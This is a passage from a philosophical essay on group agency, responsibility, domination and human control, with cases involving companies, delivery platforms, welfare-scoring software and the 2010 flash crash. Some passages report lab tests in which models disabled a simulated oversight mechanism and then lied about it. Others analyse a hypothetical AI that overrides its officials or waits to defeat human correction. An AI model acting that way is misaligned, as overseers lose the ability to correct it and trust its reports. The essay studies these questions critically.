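A company can act only if some of its members act. If Aleah's manager dismisses her, it may seem like double counting to say that both he and Amazon dismissed her.

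List replies that the manager's act is part of how the company acts, but this doesn't make everything the company does the manager's act. A payroll clerk who closes Aleah's account also contributes to her dismissal, perhaps without knowing about it, but hasn't dismissed anyone. We would double-count power only if we added the manager's power over Aleah to Amazon's, as if she had two masters of equal standing. The manager's power comes with his job and will pass to whoever replaces him.

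The objection has less force against AI systems because people aren't parts of them. List points out that the humans who design and run an AI system are causes of what it does, whereas the members of a company make up the company. He compares the designers to parents, who helped to shape their adult children but aren't normally responsible for what those children do. The comparison is rather generous to designers, because they can retrain a system or withdraw it from the market, while parents have no similar control over an adult child.

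### Who takes the blame

A more practical worry is that if companies and machines count as agents, the people behind them will escape responsibility. A director could blame the company for a disaster, and a company could blame its software.

List argues that refusing to recognise group agents can have the same effect. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy from top to bottom, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate, partly because the law didn't treat the company as a responsible agent. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap. Holding the company responsible would help fill it, and a court could fine the company or take away its licence.

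Treating a company as an agent needn't excuse the people involved. On List's account, people remain responsible for what a company or an AI system does if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation or machine that did it. A company's guilt for poor safety procedures is separate from a manager's guilt for ignoring a warning, and a court can punish both.

A gap in responsibility doesn't prove that there is an agent to fill it. As List says, a hurricane isn't responsible for the damage it does just because nobody else is. To be responsible, an agent must be able to judge what is right and wrong and respond to that judgment, have the information it needs, and control its choice. Most animals fail the first condition. List thinks that well-organised companies can meet it, because they have procedures for deciding what is permissible, such as ethics committees, and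 because outsiders can challenge their decisions with reasons. Others, including Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, deny that companies or robots can be morally responsible.

In 2021 List thought that existing AI systems were still a long way from being moral agents. Chatbots now discuss right and wrong fluently, but a system's explanation of its conduct means little unless the reasons it gives guide what it does. In laboratory tests, some of the models that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism later made false statements about it. Fining a program that owns nothing would also have little effect. To prevent people from escaping blame by saying "the algorithm did it", List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if the system can itself be held responsible or human representatives take full responsibility for it, with money or insurance to pay for any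 harm.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking its quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only where there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. That seems a fair criticism of the theory, since agreeing to accept liability doesn't make someone guilty of what a machine does. It is less damaging to the policy, because an injured patient needs compensation, and the law can make someone pay it without settling who was to blame.

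### Applying the tests

In the table, "company" means a firm like Amazon, and "delivery platform" means the company, app, riders, restaurants and customers together. The last row uses List's conditions for being responsible.

| Test | Company | Delivery platform | Stock market | Current AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a difference (Latour) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interactive, autonomous and adaptable (Floridi and Sanders) | Yes | Yes, if we look at its prices and job offers | Yes, if we look only at its prices | Varies: a chatbot that waits for prompts is barely autonomous, while a system working alone on a long task is |
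| Predictable as an agent (Dennett) | Yes | Only in part; its members want different things | In part for beliefs, no for goals | Often, though it is easy to ascribe the wrong goal |
| Has beliefs and goals and acts on them (List and Pettit) | Yes, if well organised | No, but the company that runs it does | No | Disputed; the case is best for systems that carry out long tasks |
| Can be morally responsible (List) | Disputed; List says some can | Only the company, if anyone | No | Not shown |

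Farrell and Shalizi point out that the largest language models are so expensive to train that companies update them only at long intervals, while the models that choose posts and advertisements are much cheaper and can change far more quickly. A recommendation system may therefore pass the adaptability part of the test more easily than a chatbot, even though the chatbot seems more like a person.

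The delivery platform is the case most likely to cause confusion. If a rider says that "the platform" cut his pay, he may mean the company, which is an agent and could be his master. He may mean the app, which carries out the company's pricing policy. Or he may mean the whole arrangement, in which he, the restaurants and the customers have different aims. That arrangement is no more an agent than a stock market is. Neorepublicans can accept his complaint in the first sense, and can usually redirect it to the company in the second.

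No test of agency stricter than Floridi and Sanders's supports the factory owner who says that the market rules him. He can't consistently say that the market has a will when he complains about it and deny it when someone asks where that will is. If the market does dominate him, it must be because domination doesn't require an agent, as Roberts and others argue.

List thinks a group agent is already a kind of AI system, with people in place of electronics, so a company that replaces some of its people with AI can still be an agent, but it may be harder to hold responsible. The programme for the University of Oxford's conference *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group agent made up of humans and AI can be blameworthy. If nobody on the staff can understand or answer a moral objection any more, List's reasons for treating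 the company as responsible become much weaker, even though it still has goals and pursues them.

Passing a test for agency doesn't give a thing power, either. An AI system that compares flights may be an agent in List's sense, but it doesn't dominate anyone. The software that sets Aleah's rate greatly influences her day, and would still do so if it failed every test but Latour's. Even if it passed them all, Amazon would still hold the power over her as long as it could overrule the software.

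## How much power counts as domination, and when it begins

Amazon could overrule the software that sets Aleah's rate, and neorepublicans think Amazon can dominate her by having this ability, even in weeks when nobody uses it. But almost everyone can interfere with her somehow. A strong neighbour could knock her down, a stranger could slash her tyres, and another customer could take the last seat in the café. If they all dominate her, it hardly seems worth complaining that a technology company does too.

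Philosophers call this the problem of cheap domination. It threatens the present-tense reading because supporters of that reading often argue from what a feed, a score or an app *could* do to people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the trouble is that domination would be an unavoidable part of living with other people, so it would make little sense to call it unjust. Domination can be common and still be unjust, as slavery was in ancient Rome.

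Mira, who sells cakes online, deals with three systems that make useful test cases. A recommendation feed picks the videos she watches. When she asks her bank for a loan for a bigger oven, it checks her credit score, which a separate company calculates. Her customers pay through a platform that can freeze her account and hold the money. All three systems could make some of her choices worse, but a useful theory of domination wouldn't give her the same complaint against each.

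### Gentle giants and coalitions

The simplest counterexample to the neorepublican theory is the gentle giant, a man who could overpower anyone around him but never does. He has the capacity to interfere, as does a very persuasive person who could talk gullible people out of their savings. If the state's main job is to reduce domination, it would apparently have to do something about physical strength and persuasiveness.

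Dowding (2011), in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, raised the difficulty that whatever a person wants to do, some group of other people could stop her by acting together, even if none of them is unusually strong. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, used a similar thought to argue that nobody can be free in the republican sense. Citizens must be powerful enough to resist their government, or it will dominate them. But if they are that powerful, they can also band together against any individual.

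List and Pettit answer the coalition problem as they did the case of the professor and his students, by saying that only an organised group can dominate. Simpson noticed that this is awkward for republicans, who rely on citizens to protest in the streets against a tyrant, because those citizens aren't organised in that way either. Republicans need to explain why such a crowd has power over a government while a crowd of strangers has none over a passer-by.

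In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) explain what a collection of people needs before it has the power of a team. They use Lovett's idea of latent teams, such as diners who could count on one another to throw out a homeless man. In their example, a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of the people who live along her route could attack her, though none could do it alone. Even if two of them want to, they don't dominate her unless each knows that the other wants to, and knows that the other knows it. They also need an obvious plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society, neither can safely ask around to find out whether anyone else wants to attack her.

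In a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, each white customer knew without asking that the others would back him up if he told a Black customer to leave. Lovett and Pettit conclude that the white customers dominated the Black customer whether or not any of them spoke to him.

This also gives them a reply to Simpson. In a democracy with a tradition of protest, people who resist a coup can expect others to join them, but they have no shared plan for persecuting a random baker. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, compares these people to drivers, who can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no joint plan for attacking cyclists. The reply is convincing for the random baker but less so for members of a despised minority, because widespread prejudice can give people such a plan. Simpson cites the Dalits in India, and Lovett and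 Pettit agree that it takes good government to make such attacks unlikely.

In Mira's case, the restriction to organised groups and latent teams excludes the passing strangers but none of the three companies, since companies are highly organised. It also excludes the banks as a group. If ten banks each refuse her a loan because of the same score, they aren't relying on one another, and each would have refused her whatever the others did. They are like shoppers whose separate purchases move a price. The company that calculates the score differs from the banks because it can change what all ten do.

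The same restriction should also count against the claim that humans are still in charge because they could all stop using a platform, or shut the machines down, if they wanted to. If the mere possibility of uniting gives strangers no power over the jogger, it gives users no power over the platform either. Users would need a plan and would need to know that others would join in. Pettit makes this point about tyranny when he calls it a fallacy to argue, as the sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie did, that subjects who keep a despot in power by obeying him must also be able to bring him down by stopping. Each subject obeys because he expects the rest to obey, and there may be no plan that would let him expect the rest to stop.

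### Power enough to impose

The gentle giant can hit people without anyone's help, so organisation is irrelevant to his case. One reply is that being able to hit someone, in the sense that matters to a theory of domination, takes more than physical ability. If he would go to prison for it, he is much less able to do it in that sense. On this view, where the police are effective, not every strong man is a dominator.

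The philosopher Christopher McCammon's dissertation, *Re[Public]an Reasons* (2015), argues that domination requires more than the capacity to interfere. A dominator must have "impositional" power, which is the power to make refusing worse than cooperating across a wide range of possible demands. A slave owner has it because he can make almost any order less painful to obey than to disobey. The man who takes the last seat in the café can annoy you, but he can't make you do anything. Impositional power still isn't sufficient for domination, since a court has it too. In a later formulation, McCammon is also concerned with power governed only by the powerful person's own view of what ought to happen.

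By this test, the three systems differ in how much power they have over Mira. The feed influences what she sees, and perhaps how many people see her cakes, but it has little means of forcing her to change her mind once she has made a decision. The scoring company can make it expensive for her to miss a debt payment, so it can enforce only a narrow range of demands. That range would widen if landlords and employers also began to ask for the score. The payment platform has the most power of the three. If nearly all her income passes through it and she has nowhere else to go, it could demand higher fees, her customer records or the end of a product line, and she would lose her business if she refused any of these. If she could switch to a rival in an afternoon, the platform would lose most of that power.

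Pettit reaches a similar ranking without McCammon's test. He says any uncontrolled power over a choice may be bad to some degree, but it becomes the domination of a *person* only when it threatens her basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for flourishing in her society, such as speaking, moving house, making contracts and getting material resources. Even for these choices, she needs only enough protection to pass the eyeball test, and some possible penalties are too trivial to count. Taking payment from customers is plausibly part of a basic liberty, while seeing one cookery video instead of another isn't.

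Any threshold of this kind can miss the combined effect of many small choices if it is applied to each one separately. A feed may make hundreds of trivial selections a day for years, and together they could matter more to Mira than one refused loan. Whether they do depends on how much feeds change people, and Aytac's evidence on that was mixed. The objection that too much now counts as domination is therefore strongest against sweeping claims about feeds and weakest against claims about a company that controls whether somebody gets paid.

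### The mugger in the park

Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, doubts that the amount of power is the right thing to look at. A mugger in a park points a gun at you and demands your valuables. Pettit counts this as domination, and Gädeke asks when the domination began and who else is dominated. If it began when he pointed the gun, domination seems to be just interference. If carrying the gun is enough, he dominates everyone within range, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him.

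Pettit adds two conditions to the second answer. The mugger must have his gun with him, since a gun at home gives him only a potential power. He must also be aware of you and of what he could do to you. These conditions exclude visitors he hasn't seen, but Gädeke thinks they still don't explain what separates domination from an ordinary threat.

Her own answer, as with the escaped slave who robs a slave owner, depends on their society. In one society, the police and courts do nothing when men rob women. The mugger's power over women there is *robust*, because he doesn't need darkness or an empty park, and he dominates the women he has noticed. He doesn't dominate the men, though he could shoot them just as easily, because he would be punished for robbing them. In another society, the police would arrest him whoever his victim was. His power there is *opportunistic* because it ends when somebody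 turns up, so he dominates nobody, though he is a danger to everyone in the park.

A thief who breaks into Mira's payment account is like the mugger in the second park. The platform is closer to the mugger in the first, because courts enforce its terms and banks and customers go along with its decisions. But Gädeke would also ask whether the arrangement gives Mira a lower standing than other people, not just a weaker bargaining position. Her theory fits credit scoring best. Suppose everyone from Mira's district gets a lower score, and lenders treat it as a plain fact about the people who live there. Then even residents who have never asked for a loan have a lower standing, much as a woman in the first park is still subject to sexist norms when she hides behind a tree. A feed would be comparable only if it regularly buried posts by people whom others already considered not worth hearing.

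I find this better as an account of racism and sexism than as a complete account of domination. Lovett and Pettit still say that the mugger dominates you, if only while he has you alone, and someone with a gun at her head does seem to be at another person's mercy. A kidnapper who keeps a prisoner for years is even harder for Gädeke to explain. She treats this as a limiting case and asks why the neighbours and the police did nothing, but the prisoner would seem to have a master even if the neighbours had no way of knowing.

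Gädeke thinks of domination as a practice among humans, so she doesn't consider a god or an alien too powerful for humans to control. Her theory therefore can't settle whether a superintelligence would dominate people, though it may be very useful for understanding the companies trying to build one.

### Power that nobody uses

Pettit and Lovett count unused power as domination, so even a kindly slave owner dominates his slaves. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman objects that this makes all caring relationships suspect, because even a nurse who would never harm a patient could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. Pettit has accepted something close to this, saying that in a state of nature, with no law to protect children, loving parents dominate them as much as cruel ones do. Friedman proposes to count only "actual or attempted arbitrary interference". Corey Katz, who writes about what we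 owe to future generations, imagines that Columbus had sailed round the edge of the Americas and gone home without landing. Europeans would still have had the power to destroy the societies there, but it would be strange to call this a history of European domination.

Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to beat up only the Black ones. If domination depends only on capacity, he dominates the white children just as much. Defenders of this view can agree that the Black children are far worse off, but attribute the difference to wrongs other than domination. A payment platform that could freeze any account but froze only those of migrants would raise the same question of whether it dominated all its users equally.

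The best reply to Friedman comes from feminist philosophers. A woman who avoids her husband's violence by flattering him and keeping out of his way suffers no interference, so Friedman's definition wrongly implies that she escapes domination by placating him. This problem doesn't arise in Katz's example, since people who had never heard of Columbus would have had no reason to placate him. There is also a position between the two, based on Thomas Wartenberg's point that past uses of power can shape a relationship long afterwards. A worker who has seen her boss fire others will do as she is told, though he has never threatened her.

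### Year 1, year 4 or year 5

The dispute affects when anyone should say that machines began to dominate people. Imagine an AI system that runs a country's payments. In year 1 it gains the ability to override the officials in charge of it, and nothing outside it would stop it. For three years it does what they ask. In year 4 it overrides them by blocking payments they have approved. In year 5 an auditor notices. Assume that the system counts as an agent and has known about its ability since year 1.

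Most theories put the start of domination in year 1 or year 4. Year 5 matters in Niko Kolodny's theory, which holds that the real complaint is about *subordination*, or ranking beneath another person, rather than domination. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, one person's greater power subordinates another only when those involved register it in some way.

| Theory | What it requires | When it begins |
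|---|---|---|
| Pettit and Lovett | An agent with an unchecked ability to interfere | Year 1 |
| McCammon | Enough unchecked power to make refusal cost more than obedience, over a wide range of demands | Year 1, if control of payments gives it that much power |
| Friedman | Actual or attempted interference | Year 4 |
| Katz | Harm to people who can't resist | Year 4, if the blocked payments hurt anyone |
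| Gädeke | An ability that social norms support and that gives some people a lower standing | Depends on the society, not on the machine's abilities alone |
| Kolodny | A person whose greater power others register | Year 5, but only if there is a person behind the system |

Gädeke's entry could be earlier than year 1 if the country already treats the system's decisions as final and gives some people no right to question them. Those people may have been dominated since the country adopted that rule. The entry could instead be "never" if officials would remove the ability as soon as they found it, because the system would then be more like the mugger whom the police will arrest. Kolodny's entry has a condition because he thinks only natural persons can rank above one another, so a machine acting on its own could never subordinate anybody.

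On Pettit's view, the auditor's discovery only changes what people know. He says that someone can learn afterwards that she was dominated for a time without realising it. But the system's own knowledge does matter, because a man who doesn't know there is a gun in his bag can't choose to use it. If the system had not recognised its ability until year 2, its domination would have begun then.

In year 0, engineers were already worried that the system might one day be able to override them. Pettit distinguishes what is *possible for* an agent from the possibility *that* an agent will come to have some power. In year 1 it is possible for the system to override the officials, but in year 0 it is only possible that such a system will exist. People in year 0 have a reason to worry, which grows with the probability, but nothing dominates them yet. So even if a superintelligence is likely by 2035,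 it doesn't follow that it dominates anybody today.

That distinction limits the present-tense reading, but the capacity view also creates a problem for people who hold the future-event reading. They expect that a machine will one day use its power to defeat human correction. The machine must have that power to use it, so if Pettit and Lovett are right, domination begins no later than the takeover, and earlier if the machine waits at all. The difference would hardly matter if the machine acted within minutes of becoming able to, but Bostrom's argument gives some reason to expect it to wait, since a machine that could win but wasn't certain of it might keep cooperating while it improved its chances. Sparrow's friendly superintelligence would have the power but never use it to defeat correction.

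A capacity theorist who expects a takeover should therefore expect a period in which the machine already dominates people but everything seems normal. The machine's good behaviour wouldn't show that domination hadn't begun, so people would have to find out what it was capable of doing.

### Internal restraint and external checks

Many people would be content with a system that could harm them but reliably doesn't. For neorepublicans, whether such a system dominates them depends on what stops it from harming them. Lovett argued in 2010 that self-restraint by the powerful doesn't reduce domination. Pettit says that only outside checks, or internal forces strong enough to disable the agent, such as a deep-seated neurosis, reduce it.

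The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that this concern is only about how likely harm is, since what matters is the prospect of interference and not the mere potential for it. Some invented figures show where his view differs from the view that the potential alone matters.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it turns hostile | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that it succeeds in doing harm if it does | 90% | 0.9% |
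| Overall chance of harm | 0.09% | 0.09% |

System A has an excellent character and no outside safeguards, while system B has a doubtful character and very good safeguards. If only the prospect of harm matters, the two are equivalent. Lovett and Pettit would look at the second row, because they want people to be protected *however* the powerful agent is inclined. On their view, A dominates people and B scarcely does. They needn't say that B is always preferable. If A's chance of turning hostile were one in a million, people would be much safer with A, just as they are better off with a kind master than a cruel one, but A would still dominate them.

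For Kolodny, by contrast, goodwill can be enough to end subordination. Pettit illustrates this with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald were entirely well disposed and took no advantage of the power the law gave him over Nora, he would no longer subordinate her, but he would still dominate her, because only a change in the law could take that power away.

Training an AI system to behave well is hard to place in this scheme, because the engineers are outside the system but produce a disposition inside it. If the system can still consider harming people and decides against it, it resembles the kind slave owner. If training has made it incapable of choosing harm, it may fall under Pettit's exception for disabling forces, which would make it like the machine that Sparrow agreed would leave people free. The two cases are hard to tell apart, since both systems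 behave well until something changes. A rule that no account can be frozen without two officials' separate keys is much easier to inspect than a trained disposition.

It also matters who controls the software. Suppose the payment platform's software can't freeze Mira's account unless a manager approves. The software then has no power of its own over her, but she depends on the manager, and so on the company. Republicans disagree about whether she must share in controlling that power herself, or whether allies or well-designed laws can do it for her. On most of their accounts, the company would have less power over her if a court would reliably order it to release her money within a few days, though it could still freeze the account first. How much less would depend on whether she could pay for her flour in the meantime.

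## What control is, and whether humanity ever had it

If a court could make the payment platform release Mira's money within a few days, the court and the legislators who wrote the law would have some control over the platform, but Mira would have very little. The working definition of control, the ability to steer and correct something, doesn't specify how much of this ability people need to count as being in control, or whether they can share it. These questions matter because critics of the claim that humans have lost control to machines reply that humans never had it.

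### Four accounts of control

Between 2013 and 2019, AI systems in the Netherlands picked out "high-risk" applicants for welfare benefits. The systems discriminated against some groups, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud in what became known as the childcare benefits scandal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* says the software presumably looked for features related to nationality and income.

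Suppose, in a simplified case of this kind, that Leila claims childcare benefit. Software gives her claim a high risk score, and an official who can see the score but not the reasons for it stops her payments. She writes to explain her circumstances, and nobody replies for a year. Whether anyone controls the decision to stop her payments depends on which account of control we use.

In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett proposed that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. A child controls a toy car if she can make it go forwards, turn or stop as she likes. She doesn't have to be able to make it fly, because flying isn't one of its normal states. Dennett added in a later lecture, *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), that causing something is different from controlling it. An archer causes her arrow to land where it does, but she can't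 steer it after it leaves the bow.

The benefits office controls Leila's payment in Dennett's sense, since it can pay her, suspend the payment or end it. But the office also wants the software to flag people who cheat and nobody else. It can't bring that about without knowing what the software responds to. So whether the office is in control depends on what it is supposed to control.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used the term "guidance control" for the kind of control that makes people morally responsible for what they do. It has two conditions. The process by which someone decides must respond to reasons, so that strong reasons to act differently would lead to a different action in a good range of cases. The process must also be the person's own, meaning they have taken responsibility for it. An agoraphobic who knows he should go into the street to help someone,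 but can't, fails the first condition, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second.

Guidance control doesn't require the ability to act differently. In one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, Sally, a learner driver, turns right in a car with dual controls. She does it well and for her own reasons, but if she had tried to go any other way, her instructor would have taken over and turned the car right. Sally has guidance control of the turn, but on Dennett's account she doesn't control the car's direction, because she can't send it left.

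The official who stopped Leila's payments is in nearly the opposite position. He could have pressed a different button, but if he stops every high-scoring claim whatever the applicant writes, his way of deciding doesn't respond to reasons. His manager can't blame the software, just as someone who decides an important question by coin toss can't blame the coin. The manager may have had guidance control over the decision to use the scores, even if nobody had it over the decision about Leila.

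Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapted guidance control to machines. They started from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments had agreed that humans must keep "meaningful" control without saying what that meant. They argue that it isn't enough to have a person present, since someone who only presses a button when a light goes on controls very little. They set two conditions instead:

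- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it, who understands what it can do and what they may have to answer for.

Their example of failed tracking is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but someone then realised that it was classifying the photographs by their background, since most of the wolves were standing in snow. Tracing resembles the way we judge a drunk driver, who is responsible for a crash because she was sober when she chose to drink. With complex machines, tracing can lead to several people. A pilot depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if they did their work badly, an accident may be their responsibility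 rather than hers.

Software that stops Leila's money because of her nationality has the same fault as the wolf program. Tracing fails too if the official doesn't know how the software works, its designers don't know how the office uses the scores, and the managers know neither. It is harder to say *whose* reasons the software should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow them to be a legislator's as well as an operator's, and accept that a system under meaningful human control may serve bad ends. If a minister wanted the office to be hard on foreigners, the software might do just what she hoped. To call it out of control, we would have to argue that her reasons weren't the relevant ones, which is a moral rather than a technical claim.

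In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that a people controls its government if its influence pushes the government in a direction the people accept. Citizens must share equally in that influence, and it must not depend on the goodwill of the government or of any powerful group. It must also be effective enough that people who lose out from a decision can attribute this to bad luck rather than to a hostile will.

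Leila could perhaps regard one wrong score as bad luck, but not if the office had flagged most of her neighbours with foreign names. If she isn't a Dutch citizen, she can't vote in national elections either, so she depends on citizens to take up her case. Journalists and members of parliament did pursue the scandal, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. The resignation is evidence of some popular control over the direction of the state, but it came years too late for families who had gone into debt.

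So the office can control Leila's payment in Dennett's sense while nobody has guidance control or meaningful control over the decision to stop it. When people complain that "a computer decides who gets benefits", they may mean that none of the officials who could switch the computer off was responding to the facts of the case.

### Delegation and its limits

People don't always lose control when they let a machine do something for them. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, distinguishes direct control from indirect control. You have direct control over a car's direction if you turn the wheel yourself, and indirect control if you have a chauffeur who follows your instructions. People can control some things only indirectly. Nobody can simply decide to be in a good mood, but someone who knows that a run in the forest usually cheers her up can go for a run.

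The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci thinks that much of the fear of automation comes from confusing the two. People often introduce a machine because they want more control over a task, and then fear that the machine is taking control away from them. *The Control Paradox* (Di Nucci 2020) gives this puzzle its name. For example, a driver who skidded on ice used to have to pump the brake pedal, and most drivers did it badly. With anti-lock brakes, she keeps her foot down while a computer releases and reapplies the brakes many times a second. She gives up direct control over the pressure on each wheel but has more control over where the car goes, which is what she cares about. *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio 2014) concludes that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in itself a reason to fear machines.

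This seems right, but it depends on what the person who delegates can still do. The same paper says that the difficult task is to work out how far people can safely delegate. Nyholm divides control into several aspects: whether a thing follows our values or instructions, whether we understand it, whether we can monitor it, whether we can intervene and how precisely, and whether we can change or stop it. The driver doesn't understand her brakes in much detail, but she can feel the car slow down and can lift her foot. The benefits office could stop its software too, but it lacked a good way of noticing that the software was wrong. It had gained control over how many claims it could check in a week, but had lost control over whether it was treating people correctly.

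People who delegate a job can also lose the skills to do it themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports three randomised trials in which some people worked on maths and reading problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then withdrew without warning. In the fractions test, these people then solved 57% of the problems, while those who had never had the assistant solved 73%. The tests came soon after the assistance, so they don't show a lasting loss of skill. Losing a skill matters more when the assistant can be wrong, because its user needs some of that skill to notice the mistakes. Few people mind that they can no longer multiply large numbers in their heads, because calculators are cheap and reliable. In a study of management consultants, those who handed over both the analysis and the checking worked quickly but learned nothing new, while those who kept the judgement to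 themselves got better at their own field.

Di Nucci's argument therefore fails when the person delegating can no longer tell whether the outcome is the one they wanted, or can't take the task back when it isn't. It also has little bearing on people who never delegated anything, such as Leila, who gained no control when the office used the software to gain more control over its caseload.

According to The Living Library, Di Nucci extends the idea to politics, where voters give power to representatives to be better governed. Recent populist revolts show that many voters feel neglected by this arrangement. If he is right, people can feel that they have lost control even when no machine is involved.

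### "We never had control"

The computer scientist Edward Lee (2021) answers the question in his title, *Are We Losing Control?*, with "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." This is a serious objection to the view that humans have already lost control to machines. If humans never controlled their machines, or the organisations and markets around them, then no machine can have taken that control away.

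Lee spent 40 years writing software and for most of that time thought of his programs as his own creations, a view he now calls "digital creationism". He thinks that the available tools, libraries and programming languages shape a program more than its author's decisions do, and that its success depends as much on the culture it enters. He compares engineers to the builders of fishing boats in Brittany, whom the French philosopher Alain described. Each builder copies an existing boat, and badly made boats sink before anyone can copy them, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Engineers similarly introduce variations, and which ones survive depends on what people use.

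In arguing against fears of AI, the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, points out that languages, laws and the price system have coordinated people's actions for centuries without being under any one person's direct control. It regards AI as just a recent example. It still calls this a kind of human control, which stretches the word. Prices may influence what millions of people do, but it is odd to say that humans controlled a result that nobody wanted and nobody can correct. The group's claim is more convincing for public policy, through which people can act together to change a result they dislike.

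Lee's conclusion is less bleak than his slogan. He says that people can "nudge" technology, and that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. But a tugboat crew that can reliably bring a supertanker into harbour has a good deal of control over it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* replies similarly to social theorists who say that outsiders can only disturb a complex system, never control it. Someone who can observe a system and reliably steer it where they want has imperfect but meaningful control over it. Lee has shown that nobody designs technology from the top down, but it doesn't follow that people had no control to lose.

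### One vote among many

The objection is partly right, as elections show. Suppose each of the other voters is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal, and they decide independently. Your vote decides the result only if the others split evenly. Two other voters can vote in four equally likely ways (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no). They split in two of these, so the chance that your vote decides the result is 1/2.

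With more voters, the chance is the number of ways the others can split evenly, divided by the total number of ways they can vote. For an even number *n* of other voters, this is roughly the square root of 2/(π*n*).

| Other voters | Chance that your vote decides |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% |

An evenly split electorate also gives you the best chance of deciding the result. If each of the 1,000 other voters has a 52% chance of voting yes, your chance falls from 2.5% to about 1.1%. With a million such voters, it is practically zero.

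On Dennett's account, a single citizen has never controlled a large democracy, because she can't drive it into whichever state she wants. She therefore had no such control to lose to computers. But the same calculation doesn't measure the control that voters have together. If all 1,001 of them want the proposal to pass, it passes, even though no single voter was decisive. This is why Pettit asks for an equal share in an effective influence rather than a vote that decides the outcome by itself.

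### Who has lost what

Lee calls the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything "patently absurd", though it is less absurd if they can act through institutions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the result isn't inevitable. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it would happen anyway. By this definition, humanity has controlled a few things. In 1987, for instance, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the agreement, and the layer has begun to recover.

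Such successes are rare, and humanity has never controlled the general direction of technology in this way. The objection succeeds here, since machines can't have taken away a power that humanity never had. They could still make agreements like the one in Montreal harder to reach, for instance by changing faster than governments can negotiate. That would be a real loss, but showing that it has happened would require evidence that governments can no longer make agreements they could once have made.

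A state that automates its benefits office or its surveillance can direct its citizens more closely, but it may have less control over its own decisions if its officials can't explain them. Control lost by one party doesn't always pass to another. In 2025, three AI companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces, according to a survey cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. If one of their systems failed, many firms could lose control of part of their work on the same day without anyone else gaining it.

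The objection is weakest when it comes to individuals in their own jobs and lives. Warehouse workers without scanners had more say over their next ten minutes than Aleah does, and an official without a risk score would have had to read Leila's letter. Even here, the comparison has to be with what really happened before, not with an ideal. Some officials were lazy or prejudiced, and a factory foreman with a stopwatch could be as hard to argue with as any software. Hussain, the London courier, thinks he is better off without a human boss.

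### The flash crash

Someone who says that humans have lost control can therefore reply that they are only making a comparison. People can have less control now than they once did even if they never had full control, just as a patient who was never healthy can get worse. This reply is sound, but the person making it has to say who had control and over what, compare two periods, and show that machines caused the loss.

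The crash of 6 May 2010 is one of the best-documented cases in which machines acted faster than people could correct them. According to a joint report that US market regulators published that September, it began at 2:32 pm, when an investment firm started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm used a program that matched its selling to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. This raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

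At 2:45 and 28 seconds, an automatic mechanism at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the contract's price began to recover. Individual shares took longer to settle, and a few sold for a penny.

Nobody could have followed those 14 seconds as they happened, let alone stepped in. The selling firm had more time, because its program had been running for more than 13 minutes when the pause came. Someone there could have switched it off if they had understood what it was doing to the market. Wiener described this danger in 1960, when he wrote that an operator with a working switch may learn too late that he should use it.

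However, the 2010 crash doesn't show that people used to control share prices. On 19 October 1987, when people still did most of the trading, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 22% in a day. Nobody could stop that fall either, and it did far more lasting damage, since the index took about two years to recover. The difference by 2010 was that people had minutes or seconds to react instead of hours. The comparative claim is therefore true of a trader who wants to understand a fall before it is over, but not of humanity's control over markets, which was poor in both years.

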